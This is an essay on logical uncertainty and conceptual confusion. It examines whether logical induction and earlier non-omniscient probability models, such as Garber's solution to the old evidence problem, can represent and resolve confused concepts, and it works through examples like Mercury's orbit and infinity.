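# Can logical induction model conceptual confusion?

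## Logical uncertainty and conceptual confusion

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences that a reasoner has not yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the method to address logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty that thinking alone could reduce, such as doubt about a distant digit of pi. People can also get stuck because they have posed a question in concepts that are contradictory, ambiguous or half-formed. This defect in the question is called conceptual confusion, and it makes searching for an answer fruitless. It is an open problem whether logical induction, or any other model of an imperfect reasoner, can represent conceptual confusion, and little has been written about it.

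### Credence and logical omniscience

A credence is a degree of belief in a sentence, given as a number from 0 to 1. In *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, the philosopher Elizabeth Jackson gives the examples of a credence of about 0.8 in going to the gym later today and one above 0.999 in the sun rising tomorrow. Betting is the traditional way to give such numbers a meaning. Someone who will pay at most 80 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Bets are a useful gauge of credence even if they do not define it. Jackson repeats a counterexample from Eriksson and Hájek, in which a Zen monk is confident that the mountain across the valley is Everest but has no preferences, and so no interest in any bet.

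Ordinary probability theory adds rules about how credences must fit together. For example, if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B), because B is true in every case where A is true.

Garrabrant and colleagues show how strict this rule is. Suppose the sentence φ, "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", is true. Then φ is provable in arithmetic, and a provable sentence follows from any sentence, including 1+1=2. The rule therefore requires P(1+1=2) ≤ P(φ), so anyone who is certain that 1+1=2 must be equally certain of φ. If the digit is not 7, the same argument applies to the negation of φ, and P(φ) must be 0. Either way, the theory rules out a probability of about one in ten, which is what most people would answer before doing the calculation.

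This result assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already sees every logical consequence of what they believe. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950. The usual defence of the probability rules is that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that look fair by the person's own credences but together lose money for certain. This defence makes the problem worse because, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) points out, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, a bookmaker needs only to know one logical fact that the customer does not. Suppose the customer will buy or sell a one-dollar ticket on φ for ten cents. A bookmaker who has computed the digit buys the ticket if the digit is a 7, sells it if not, and makes money either way, so the customer counts as irrational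 just for not having done the calculation.

Several writers, including the philosopher Ian Hacking, proposed a weaker rule that applies only once someone has proved the implication. This removes the absurdity but doesn't settle what the credence should be before the proof. Mathematicians plainly do have credences before then. For example, when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Logical induction is an attempt to specify what such credences should be. It treats them as prices in a market and requires, roughly, that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited money by trading at those prices.

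### Uncertainty and confusion

In an example from the 2016 paper, someone knows a computer's program but not its output. Their uncertainty could be of two kinds. The output might depend on a coin toss they did not see, and they would have to look at the coin because thinking can't tell them how it landed. Or the program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, which they would have to calculate because there is nothing to look at.

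Nate Soares of MIRI gives an example of conceptual confusion in *2018 Update* (2018). He recalls wondering, at the age of ten, how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides, which seems to leave 8 = 0. Soares says these thoughts consisted of "rearranged confusion", and that the best mathematicians of 1700 were no better off. Georg Cantor and others later produced more coherent concepts. In Cantor's account of the sizes of infinite collections, adding eight members to an infinite collection doesn't change its size, so 8 plus infinity is still infinity. But the ten-year-old's question about subtraction assumed an operation that does not exist, because taking an infinite collection away from the whole numbers can leave nothing, eight numbers, or infinitely many, depending on which collection is removed.

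Cantor cleared up confusion about infinity without making observations, just as one can compute a digit of pi without making any. But computing the digit requires following fixed rules further. Following the old rules for infinity further would only have produced more equations like 8 = 0, so someone had to change the rules. Soares calls this kind of work "deconfusion" and describes it as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

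Other writers distinguish confusion from uncertainty in roughly the same way. In *We are confused about agency*, Cole Wyeth writes that confusion goes beyond uncertainty or ignorance and suggests that people lack the right concepts even to begin on a subject. Wyeth doubts that this is true of agency. Commenters on the essay dispute whether the description fits, but hardly dispute what the word means. One commenter points out that a biologist after Linnaeus, with a working scheme for classifying species, might have felt that the confusion in biology was over, because he couldn't have imagined what Darwin would add. If so, people can be confused without noticing it.

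*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (Wei Dai, 2019) uses a looser definition, describing philosophy as the attempt to answer confusing questions, or questions for which no established method exists. But a question can lack an established method without being confusing. A mathematician may have no idea how to approach the twin prime conjecture while knowing exactly what "prime" and "two" mean. The mathematician then has severe logical uncertainty but no confusion about the concepts.

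Conceptual confusion itself comes in several kinds, and a model that copes with one may fail on another. The kinds examined here are these:

- An unsettled concept. The standard axioms for sets neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, and it is disputed whether the concept of a set is definite enough to decide it.
- Contradictory rules. Gottlob Frege's rules for sets led to a contradiction, and so do the everyday rules for the word "true" when someone applies them to the sentence "this sentence is false".
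- One word for several things. Newton's word "mass" covered what relativity theory treats as two quantities.
- A borderline question. Has humanity gone extinct if its descendants have engineered themselves into another species?
- A sentence without content. "It is five o'clock on the sun" has the grammar of an ordinary statement and perhaps says nothing.
- A concept not yet made precise. Before 1936 mathematicians talked about "effectively calculable" functions, those that a person could compute by following a recipe, without an exact definition of the term.

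The kinds overlap, since infinity in 1700 had contradictory rules and also did not yet have a precise definition. The orbit of Mercury is a comparison case, because the concepts involved were clear and physicists only had to work out what a theory implied.

### Is confusion a kind of uncertainty?

Few sources address this question directly. Most are blog essays and comment threads in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how agents reason and act, which includes work on logical induction. They express two broad positions.

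On one account, a confused person is uncertain about which precise reading of a sentence is meant, or about which axioms hold. A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* gives a simple version, in which a reasoner who starts with a wide range of hypotheses feels confused when new evidence makes their credences more spread out. For example, with a uniform starting distribution over a coin's bias, seeing one tail after a thousand heads increases the standard deviation by about 40 percent. This is a plausible account of being puzzled, but not of conceptual confusion, because the concepts of heads and tails are clear throughout.

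A better version appears in the replies to Richard Ngo's essay *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), which objects to the idea that ideal reasoning works with sentences that are simply true or false. One reply argues that an ambiguous statement can be read as any of several more precise ones, and that we should reason about those and ask the speaker for clarification where the difference matters. Another adds that a reasoner can have a variable for the meaning of a sentence and remain uncertain about it even after learning every physical fact.

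Neither reply works through the infinity example, but the calculation is short. "Infinity plus 8 equals infinity" is true as a claim about the sizes of collections but false as a claim about positions in an ordering, because an endless queue with eight more people placed behind all the others is a longer ordering than the endless queue alone. Someone who knows the mathematics and gives the first reading a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3 has a credence of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 in the ambiguous sentence. This needs no new methods, and it explains why asking "what do you mean by that?" so often helps. The version about axioms also has some support in the logical induction paper. Garrabrant and colleagues want a good reasoner to give some probability above zero to every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, which leaves room for rival theories of the same concept. This requirement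 does not cover a concept whose own rules contradict each other, because it applies only to consistent theories.

The opposing position holds that a credence needs a sentence with a definite meaning, and that confusion is the lack of one. The betting picture makes this vivid. A ticket on rain pays out or does not, and everyone knows how to tell. A ticket sold in 1700 on "infinity minus infinity is zero" would have had no agreed conditions for payment, so it is hard to see what its price would have measured. (The argument has a limit, since Jackson's monk shows that credence and betting can separate. But even the monk has a definite thing in mind about Everest.)

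Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, comes close to this position in *Provisionality* (2023). A mind may be uncertain between several ideas of what something is, but it may also "lack the idea itself". In the first case it can shift weight among ideas it already has, which Benson-Tilsen calls induction. In the second it has to acquire a new idea, which is called abduction. Kaarel Hänni is blunter in *5 confusion isn't going away*, the fifth in a series of notes, and judges that the project of turning all confusion into probabilities over some perfectly clear language "can't succeed in its aim", because confusion is probably useful in many different ways. Concepts work somewhat like tools or pieces of code that people keep putting to new uses. Hänni expects, without offering a proof, that a mind forced into a clear language would rebuild confused thinking inside it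 if it got very far. Hänni grants that putting probabilities on fairly clear statements, as prediction markets do, is worthwhile.

The two sides disagree most sharply over where the precise readings come from. Asking a speaker to explain more precisely helps when the speaker has a more precise thought to express. One participant in the exchange under Ngo's essay objects that often the speaker has none, because people do not think in completely unambiguous concepts. The mathematicians of 1700 could not have divided their credence between sizes and orderings, because nobody had yet separated the two. A defender of the first position can answer that the readings were present implicitly, with weights that the mathematicians could not report. But this answer implies that the reasoner already has every concept that anyone will later need, which looks much like logical omniscience, but about concepts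 instead of consequences.

### Three tests

This disagreement is hard to settle in general, but progress is easier if we take one kind of confusion at a time. For each kind, we can ask whether each model can represent the confused state, distinguish it from plain uncertainty, and resolve the confusion by its own reasoning.

Ordinary probability theory cannot even represent some confused states of mind. For example, a child might be certain that 8 plus infinity is infinity, that one may subtract the same thing from both sides of an equation, and that 8 is not 0. The first two claims imply that 8 = 0, so no coherent assignment of probabilities describes this child. A model without logical omniscience can assign certainty to all three claims at once, at least for a while. This is the main reason to think that logical induction might be useful for modeling confusion, even though Garrabrant and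 colleagues set out to model something else.

A credence alone can't distinguish confusion from uncertainty. A person might have a credence of 0.5 that a coin landed heads, 0.5 that a digit of pi is even, and 0.5 in some sentence about infinity that makes no sense. A model that represents all three only as credences of 0.5 omits an important difference, because the person can resolve the first by looking at the coin and the second by calculating the digit, but the third requires reworking the concept. A reasoner that can't tell these cases apart might keep calculating forever. A model could in principle distinguish them by something other than the credence itself, such as weights over several readings of the sentence or the way credences change with further thought.

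The requirement about the model's own reasoning rules out models that are simply given the right concepts. Someone could write Cantor's definitions into a model by hand, and it would answer questions about infinity correctly, but Cantor would have done the reasoning. People can stop being confused by being told. Soares stresses that deconfusion passes from person to person, and the ten-year-old had become clear about infinity by the age of twenty through exposure to other people's concepts. But someone has to develop those concepts first. Soares's other example is electromagnetism, where Michael Faraday had intuitions that filled hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and James Clerk Maxwell found the language that reduced them to three lines. A model passes if it can do something like Maxwell's part for at least one confusion. Requiring it to reach a final state with no confusion left would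 be too strict. Benson-Tilsen suspects that some concepts, including set and truth, stay open to revision by their nature, and Hänni expects people to become clearer about any given question while their interests keep moving on to things they don't yet understand.

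## Mercury's orbit: learning what a theory implies

In November 1915 Albert Einstein became much more confident in general relativity without making any new observation. Mercury moves in an ellipse that slowly turns, so its perihelion, the point closest to the sun, shifts a little with each orbit. Newton's theory explains most of this shift by the pull of the other planets, but astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that it left about 43 arcseconds per century unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Einstein calculated that general relativity accounts for the remainder.

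In modern notation, general relativity predicts an extra turn per orbit of 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)), where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the sun, c the speed of light, a half the length of the ellipse and e a measure of how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the extra turn adds up to about 43 arcseconds per century.

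Nobody could see this result just by looking at the equations. In 1913 Einstein and Michele Besso had done the same calculation for an earlier version of the theory and got only 18 arcseconds. A physicist who understood the 1915 theory could therefore be quite unsure what it implied for Mercury. This was logical uncertainty without any obvious conceptual confusion. "Perihelion" and "arcsecond" had settled meanings, and the calculation followed known rules. While developing the equations, Einstein had long misunderstood what coordinates mean in such a theory, but calculating the orbit from the finished equations did not depend on settling that.

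### The problem of old evidence

Ordinary probability theory has trouble even with this case. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out the difficulty in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). On the Bayesian account of science, evidence E supports a theory T if learning E raises the credence in T. The new credence is

P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E).

By 1915 physicists were already certain of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, so P(E) = 1. Then P(E | T) = 1 as well, and the formula reduces to P(T | E) = P(T). By this formula, the anomaly could not raise anyone's credence in general relativity, although physicists considered it some of the best evidence for the theory. Glymour also gave the examples of Copernicus, who relied on observations made over thousands of years, and Newton, who argued for universal gravitation from laws that Kepler had already established.

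Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), separates two questions. The first is why Mercury's orbit still counts as good evidence today, even though thinking about it no longer makes physicists more confident. One possible answer is that it would raise the credence of someone who hadn't known about it. The second is how the orbit raised Einstein's credence in 1915. The same answer doesn't help with this question, because Einstein already knew about the anomaly when he became more confident.

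Bas van Fraassen (1988), in *The problem of old evidence*, doubts that we can say what the imaginary scientists would have believed. Nineteenth-century science would have had to develop differently for the anomaly to stay unknown, and we can't tell whether the scientists it produced would have taken Einstein seriously.

Old evidence creates a puzzle when someone discovers that a theory fits it. If they instead built the theory specifically to fit E, the fit is no surprise and gives them no further reason to believe the theory. Garber concludes that learning that T entails E raised Einstein's credence in T. A logically omniscient reasoner could never learn this, because it would have known it from the start.

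### Garber's extra sentence

A reasoner could learn a logical fact by correcting the credences that the fact shows to be wrong. On discovering that T entails E, the reasoner sets P(E | T) to 1 and adjusts everything else to fit. Garber finds this idea in I. J. Good's work and rejects it for three reasons. It doesn't determine whether P(T) should rise, fall or stay the same. It treats logical learning differently from learning by observation. And it gives the wrong answer about Mercury, because E was already certain, so P(E | T) was already 1 and there was nothing to correct.

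Garber instead treats "T entails E" as something a person can be unsure of and then learn. This seems to conflict with the requirement that every logical truth have a credence of 1. To avoid this conflict, Garber treats the theory of probability like a "hand-held calculator" into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter for the problem at hand. He gives up the picture of a Bayesian reasoner as a scientific robot with one language for everything.

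For Mercury, three sentences are enough: T, E and "T entails E", which Garber writes as T ⊢ E. The calculator treats each as an unanalysed whole, without access to the equations inside T or the proof that would establish T ⊢ E. The possible states of the world are then the ways of marking the three sentences true or false, and T ⊢ E is false in some of them. So a credence between 0 and 1 in T ⊢ E does not expose the scientist to a set of bets that loses in every state.

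To give the new sentence some of the character of entailment, Garber adds one rule, based on modus ponens, the inference from "A" and "A entails B" to "B":

P(A and B and A ⊢ B) = P(A and A ⊢ B).

This rule assigns zero credence to the possibility that A is true and A entails B but B is false. Garber proves that an agent can follow it without being logically omniscient. In a language with infinitely many basic sentences, some credence functions obey the rule and assign every entailment sentence a value strictly between 0 and 1, except those in which a tautology entails a contradiction.

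Garber's own numerical example fits Mercury directly. The scientist is certain of E, so only four possibilities have any credence:

| | T entails E | T does not entail E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| T is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

Before the calculation, the scientist's credence in T is 0.4. When the scientist learns that T entails E, only the first column remains, and the credence in T rises to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. The change does not come from observing E, since E was certain throughout.

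The increase depends on the starting credences. In the table, the scientist thinks T is much more likely to entail E if T is true (0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75) than if T is false (0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17). Garber shows that learning T ⊢ E raises the credence in T exactly when the first figure is larger than the second. If the entries were instead 0.1 and 0.3 in the top row and 0.3 and 0.3 in the bottom row, the totals for T and for T ⊢ E would be the same, but learning T ⊢ E would lower the credence in T from 0.4 to 0.25.

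The modus ponens rule allows both tables, though Garber doesn't spell out why. When E is certain, as it is in the situation Garber set out to explain, adding "and E" to a sentence leaves its credence unchanged. The two sides of the rule are then always equal, so the rule places no restriction on the new sentence, T ⊢ E.

Ellery Eells's *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990) sets out how Richard Jeffrey derived a further result from this rule. Jeffrey also considers the sentence that T entails not-E, which here means that general relativity gives the wrong figure for Mercury. Since E is certain, the rule implies that learning this sentence would reduce the scientist's credence in T to zero. Suppose that credence would not fall if the scientist learned only that one of the two sentences is true, either that T entails E or that T entails not-E. The credence after learning this is an average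 of the credences the scientist would have after learning each sentence. Learning that T entails not-E contributes zero to the average, so learning that T entails E must raise the credence in T.

Eells objects that the supposition often fails. If a scientist has a credence of 0.6 in T and thinks a right answer and a wrong answer equally likely, then learning which one T gives lowers the credence in T to 0.5 at most. Yet a match could still be striking support for T. Eells imagines a pessimistic investigator who suspects that Einstein's equations imply something precise about Mercury and expects it to be wrong. Eells thinks no general formula will identify when learning an entailment should raise the credence in a theory, because that depends on what the theory and the evidence are about. Jeffrey gives an example in which an entailment counts against a theory. If a theory of acupuncture turned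 out to imply the correct gravitational red shift, we should doubt the theory, because one that implies something so remote from its subject probably implies everything and so contradicts itself.

### Does the new sentence mean "entails"?

Van Fraassen's main objection is that Garber has to show that the sentence the scientist learns means that T entails E, and obeying modus ponens does not show this. If we read "A ⊢ B" as "A and B", modus ponens still holds, because B is true whenever "A and B" is true. Garber concedes this in a note, and also lists several ordinary features of entailment that the rule leaves out. For example, if A entails B and B entails C, then A should entail C, but the rule permits credences that violate this.

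The problem is worse for the Mercury table because the rule places no restriction on T ⊢ E there. If T ⊢ E instead meant "a respected colleague finds T beautiful", the numbers would be the same, including the rise from 0.4 to 0.75.

The natural response is to add more rules, and van Fraassen tries the obvious candidate, conditional proof, which lets us conclude that A entails B if B follows whenever we suppose A. In terms of credence, the rule is roughly that if B is certain given A now, and would stay certain given A after anything the reasoner might learn, then A ⊢ B is certain too. Van Fraassen proves that adding this rule to modus ponens reduces "A entails B" to the material conditional, which is true unless A is true and B is false.

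Modus ponens guarantees that A ⊢ B is never more credible than the material conditional. Now suppose the reasoner learns the material conditional. Their credence that A is true and B is false drops to zero, and ordinary updating keeps it there whatever they learn next, so conditional proof makes A ⊢ B certain. A ⊢ B is therefore never less credible than the material conditional either, and the two always have the same credence. But anyone certain of E already rules out T being true and E false, so they would already be certain of T ⊢ E and could not learn it in 1915, as the Mercury case requires.

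So with only modus ponens, the symbol could mean almost anything, but adding conditional proof makes it mean something the scientist already knew. Van Fraassen considers avoiding the second problem by applying conditional proof to credences the scientist might have had without knowing E, but this again requires imagining scientists who had never heard of the anomaly.

Garber replies that the calculator does not contain the meaning of T or E either, since nothing in the table makes T a theory of gravity. The scientist supplies that meaning from outside, by choosing the starting credences and recognising when an observation or a proof has settled a sentence. If this is acceptable for T and E, it should be acceptable for T ⊢ E. Garber allows that ⊢ may stand for different relations in different investigations, and Eells agrees that an adequate solution need not choose one. Van Fraassen finds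 this puzzling, because the value of Garber's proposal was that it identified what Einstein had learned. A Bayesian could already have said that Einstein must have learned something, and named it without knowing what it was.

I think that Garber's reply works for Einstein, who knew perfectly well what it is for equations to yield a figure.

It doesn't apply to someone who is confused, because then the meaning is missing outside the calculator too. For example, a physicist who has never distinguished implying a result from merely being compatible with it might say that a theory "yields" the result in both cases. The four numbers in the table could describe this physicist as well as they describe Einstein.

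Later solutions mostly move away from strict entailment. Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, and separately Jan Sprenger, published proposals in 2015 in which the new sentence is "T explains E", where the explanation need not be a deduction. Hartmann and Fitelson also consider the best rival theory. Roughly, they require T to be at least as credible in any case where it explains the evidence as in any case where it doesn't, whether or not the rival also explains the evidence, and strictly more credible in most of these comparisons. Averaging over the cases then shows that learning that T explains E raises the credence in T. This is more plausible than a bare table of numbers, but it doesn't answer van Fraassen. The conditions describe how the new sentence affects the credence in T, and "a reliable colleague reports that T explains E" could satisfy them equally well.

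These proposals have had a mixed reception. David Kinney, in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* (2019), accepts Garber's original solution for the sake of argument but finds the newer ones either unsound or under-motivated. Sprenger's version evaluates the evidence from a standpoint at which the scientist does not yet know it. Fabian Pregel, in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"* (2023), objects that the task was to explain how an insight raised the credence of a scientist who already knew the evidence. Colin Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017), rejects the approach and argues that classical Bayesianism already has a straightforward solution.

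In Garber's model, a reasoner can assign a credence to a symbol whose meaning is barely fixed, learn that it is true, and change other credences in response. The model can therefore represent a confused state of mind, but the credences don't show that it is confused. Learning that the symbol is true doesn't clear up the confusion either, because updating changes the credences but not the symbol's meaning.

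### Three other ways to drop omniscience

Garber's model also assumes more omniscience than it may seem to. Eells points out that the scientist must still be certain of every tautology that can be built from the sentences in the calculator, including ones far too long for anyone to check. Yet the scientist may doubt a truth as simple as "every planet is a planet" if it goes into the calculator as an unanalysed sentence. Eells would prefer a model in which the complexity of a logical truth determines whether the scientist must be certain of it.

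In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Ian Hacking keeps the usual rules of probability but replaces logical possibility with personal possibility. A sentence is personally possible for someone who does not know that it is false. For instance, a person must give a sentence a credence of 1 if its negation is not personally possible for them. If it is not personally possible for two sentences to both be true, the person's credence that one or the other is true must be the sum of their credences in each.

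Knowledge here means what an examiner tests for. A student may know p, know that p implies q, and know how to use modus ponens, yet not know q because they have never drawn the inference. Until Einstein's calculation in 1915, it was personally possible for him that general relativity gave the wrong figure for Mercury. Hacking also changes the betting argument to match, requiring that the bookmaker know no more logic than the customer.

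Eells thinks that this goes too far. If the bookmaker knows no more than the customer, a customer counts as rational as long as they have not noticed that their credences conflict. This leniency is useful for modelling confusion. The ten-year-old who is certain of contradictory rules about infinity breaks none of Hacking's rules until the child notices the contradiction. The child then has to change something, but Hacking's rules do not specify what, and they do not distinguish a mistaken premise from a defective concept.

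Hacking assigns credences to sentences because logically equivalent sentences are usually taken to express the same proposition, yet a person can accept one and doubt the other. But as Eells explains it, these sentences are unambiguous, and each expresses a proposition. This excludes cases of conceptual confusion, because it assumes that a sentence already has a definite meaning, even though the person may not know what follows from it.

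In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), Haim Gaifman instead requires credences to fit together only within the limited stock of sentences that a person is considering, and only as far as the person's deductions reach. Suppose someone asks whether a particular number n near 10¹⁰⁰ is prime. About one number in 230 of that size is prime, so 1/230 is a reasonable initial credence. If the stock also includes the sentence that n is odd, and the person checks that it is, the credence should roughly double, since every prime except 2 is odd. If the person then adds the sentence that n is the product of two particular smaller numbers, and confirms it by multiplying them, the credence drops to zero.

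In Gaifman's model, credences depend on context, because they can shift when a new sentence enters the discussion. This might help model confusion, since people often become less confused when someone introduces a distinction they had not considered. Garber similarly assumes that a scientist can add a new hypothesis to the language at any time and extend the old credences to cover it. But neither model gives a procedure for finding the new sentence, which the person has to supply. Finding it was the hard part of Cantor's work on infinity. Gaifman's sentences also belong to pure arithmetic, where each one has a fixed meaning and only its truth is in doubt.

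Paul Christiano's *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics* (2014), a technical report from MIRI, goes further towards a working procedure. It proposes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences of first-order logic, a formal language with expressions such as "for all" and "there exists", and updates them on observations. Full consistency is too expensive to compute, so Christiano replaces it with weaker constraints that a limited reasoner can satisfy. A typical local constraint on probabilities is

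P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not-B),

which is easy to check for a few sentences at a time. Satisfying it for a limited collection of sentences does not require finding every proof that connects them.

Christiano also treats mathematical theories as hidden structure behind observations. If many calculators display the same product for two large numbers, that is evidence about both the calculators and arithmetic. A mathematical theory can gain credence because it helps predict observations.

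This approach assumes less about meaning than Hacking's or Gaifman's does. The symbols of a first-order language have no built-in subject matter, so a symbol's meaning is constrained only by the probabilities of the sentences that contain it. The model could therefore include a half-understood symbol, whose role would become more definite as the probabilities settle. But the language stays fixed. If one symbol has been used for two concepts, the algorithm can change the probability of every sentence that contains it, but it never replaces the symbol with two. Logical induction, which followed two years later, also works in a fixed formal language, but it places much stronger demands on the credences a reasoner has before finding a proof.

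## How a logical inductor forms its beliefs

Garrabrant and colleagues state these demands as a single condition, that no efficiently computable betting rule can exploit the reasoner's prices. Each sentence of a formal language has a share worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price each day is the reasoner's credence in the sentence. Prices that meet the condition form a logical inductor. Each part of the condition is defined exactly, and these definitions contain most of what the framework assumes about meaning.

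### The market

The language must be able to express claims about numbers or computer programs. Its basic sentences include equations such as "1+1=2" and claims that a number with some property exists. All other sentences combine basic ones with words like "not", "and" and "or".

A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence of the language. Philosophers usually reserve the word for consistent assignments, but the framework also allows inconsistent ones, because a reasoner who has not yet done the mathematics cannot tell which assignments are consistent. For example, the 87,653rd digit of pi can be both a 7 and a 3 in the same world.

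The deductive process gives the reasoner a growing finite list of accepted sentences. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every sentence with a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. A world is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence on that day's list true and treats logical connectives correctly, so that "A and B" is true exactly when A is true and B is true. As the list grows, fewer worlds remain plausible, and the list eventually rules out those in which the digit of pi is both a 7 and a 3.

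Garrabrant and colleagues picture the prices as a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. The reasoner fills in one column a day. This separates what someone believes now from what they could work out with more time. Most people know at once that 1+1+1+1 is even, but for a long sum of ones they have to count. The price in today's column is their credence before counting.

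A trader is a rule that buys and sells shares each day in response to the prices so far. Suppose that "1+1=2" costs 90 cents, "1+1≠2" costs 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, costs 98 cents. A trader might buy four shares of the first, sell three of the second and one of the third. This costs 4 × 90 − 3 × 5 − 98 = 247 cents. The four shares of "1+1=2" are worth $4 and the shares of "1+1≠2" are worth nothing, so the trader makes $1.53 if Goldbach's conjecture is false. If it is true, the trader owes $1 on the share it sold but still makes 53 cents.

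Traders must also be efficiently computable: the time needed to compute a trader's strategy for day n can grow no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. A trader can therefore use more computing time each day, but that time can't grow exponentially.

The value of a trader's holdings can differ between plausible worlds. A trader exploits the market if there is a limit to how much money it could ever be down, in any world that is plausible at the time, but no limit to how much it could be up. For example, suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the sentence joins the accepted list on day 10, then before that it is false in some plausible worlds, and in those worlds the trader's loss reaches $4.50 on day 9. From day 10 onwards the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the trader's ten shares, which cost $5, are worth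 $10, and each new share adds 50 cents of profit. The trader is never down by more than $4.50 and its profit has no limit, so these prices do not form a logical inductor.

The limit on losses rules out reckless strategies. A trader that buys 10 shares and sells them at a profit, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, may make money every time. But the amount it puts at risk grows without limit, so it does not count as exploiting the market.

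A trader can exploit the market even if nobody ever proves any of the sentences it buys. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but prove neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents, for $5. Once "A or B" is on the list of proven sentences, at least one of A and B is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid out only on proofs would be a market in whether sentences are provable. In such a market, a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute would be worth nothing, and so would its negation. Valuing shares by plausible worlds instead makes the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, as credences should.

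### Finding the prices

It is not obvious that a logical inductor exists, because the traders respond to the prices, and the prices must still give them no way to exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that deals with a single trader first.

Suppose a trader deals in only one sentence and buys 0.6 − p shares at price p, where a negative number means selling. If the price is 0.6, the trader does nothing and cannot profit. If the trader instead always buys one share, whatever the price, the algorithm sets the price at 1 dollar, and the trader pays a dollar for a share that is never worth more than that.

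To find such prices for many sentences at once, the algorithm uses an adjustment that adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, and then limits the result to between 0 and 1. The possible lists of prices form a cube with one dimension per sentence. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous rule that moves the points of a cube around inside the cube leaves at least one point where it was, so at least one list of prices stays the same under the adjustment. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost a dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit in any world. The exact prices may be irrational, so the algorithm searches for fractions close enough to them that the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. Its total gain then stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 dollar.

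Brouwer's theorem requires the trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. Consider a trader that buys one share if the price is below 50 cents and otherwise sells one. At 49 cents it would gain 51 cents if the sentence is true, and at 50 cents it would gain 50 cents if the sentence is false, so it could profit at any price. The framework rules out such jumps. A permitted trader could shift gradually from buying one share at 49 cents to selling one at 51 cents, doing nothing at exactly 50 cents. In effect, traders can read the prices only with limited precision. The same requirement prevents paradoxes about sentences that refer to their own prices.

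The algorithm next combines all efficiently computable traders into one. A computer can list them by going through every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. Each day it runs each program up to its time limit, and a program that hasn't finished by then makes no trade. The algorithm copies each trader once for every whole-dollar budget and shrinks any trade that could make a copy lose more than its budget in some plausible world. It then mixes the copies, giving trader number k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 1/2^(k+b). Only the first n traders take part on day n, which keeps the calculation finite.

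With these weights, the mixture can never have a net loss of more than 2 dollars. If some trader in the list could exploit the prices, the mixture could too, because it receives a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited winnings and the others can lose at most 2 dollars between them. But the algorithm chooses each day's prices so that the mixture never gains more than 1 dollar in total. So no trader in the list can exploit the prices, which means the prices form a logical inductor.

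Proofs affect prices only through the traders' budgets, apart from what the traders calculate for themselves. Once a sentence is on the accepted list, a trader that keeps selling it for less than a dollar loses money in every plausible world until its budget runs out. Traders that buy the sentence lose nothing, so its price rises. The inductor's apparent change of mind is a shift of money between traders. In their shorter 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues concede that this way of updating beliefs is "not very transparent" and leave room for a more principled account.

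### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every logical inductor has many desirable properties. Most of the proofs show that if a market lacked the property, some trader could exploit it.

The simplest property is convergence, which means that the price of every sentence approaches a limit. If a price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high price, gaining at least 20 cents per cycle without ever holding more than one share.

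The limiting prices also obey the ordinary rules of probability, a property called limit coherence. They amount to a probability distribution over all the consistent ways of filling in what the axioms leave open. Provable sentences have a limiting price of 1 and refutable ones a limiting price of 0. If the axioms rule out A and B both being true, the limiting price of "A or B" is the sum of the limiting prices of A and B. If instead A settled at 30 cents, B at 40 and "A or B" at 80, a trader could make 10 cents a day by selling "A or B" and buying A and B, because the shares would cancel out in every plausible world. The limiting prices are therefore logically omniscient, but the reasoner only approaches them without ever reaching them.

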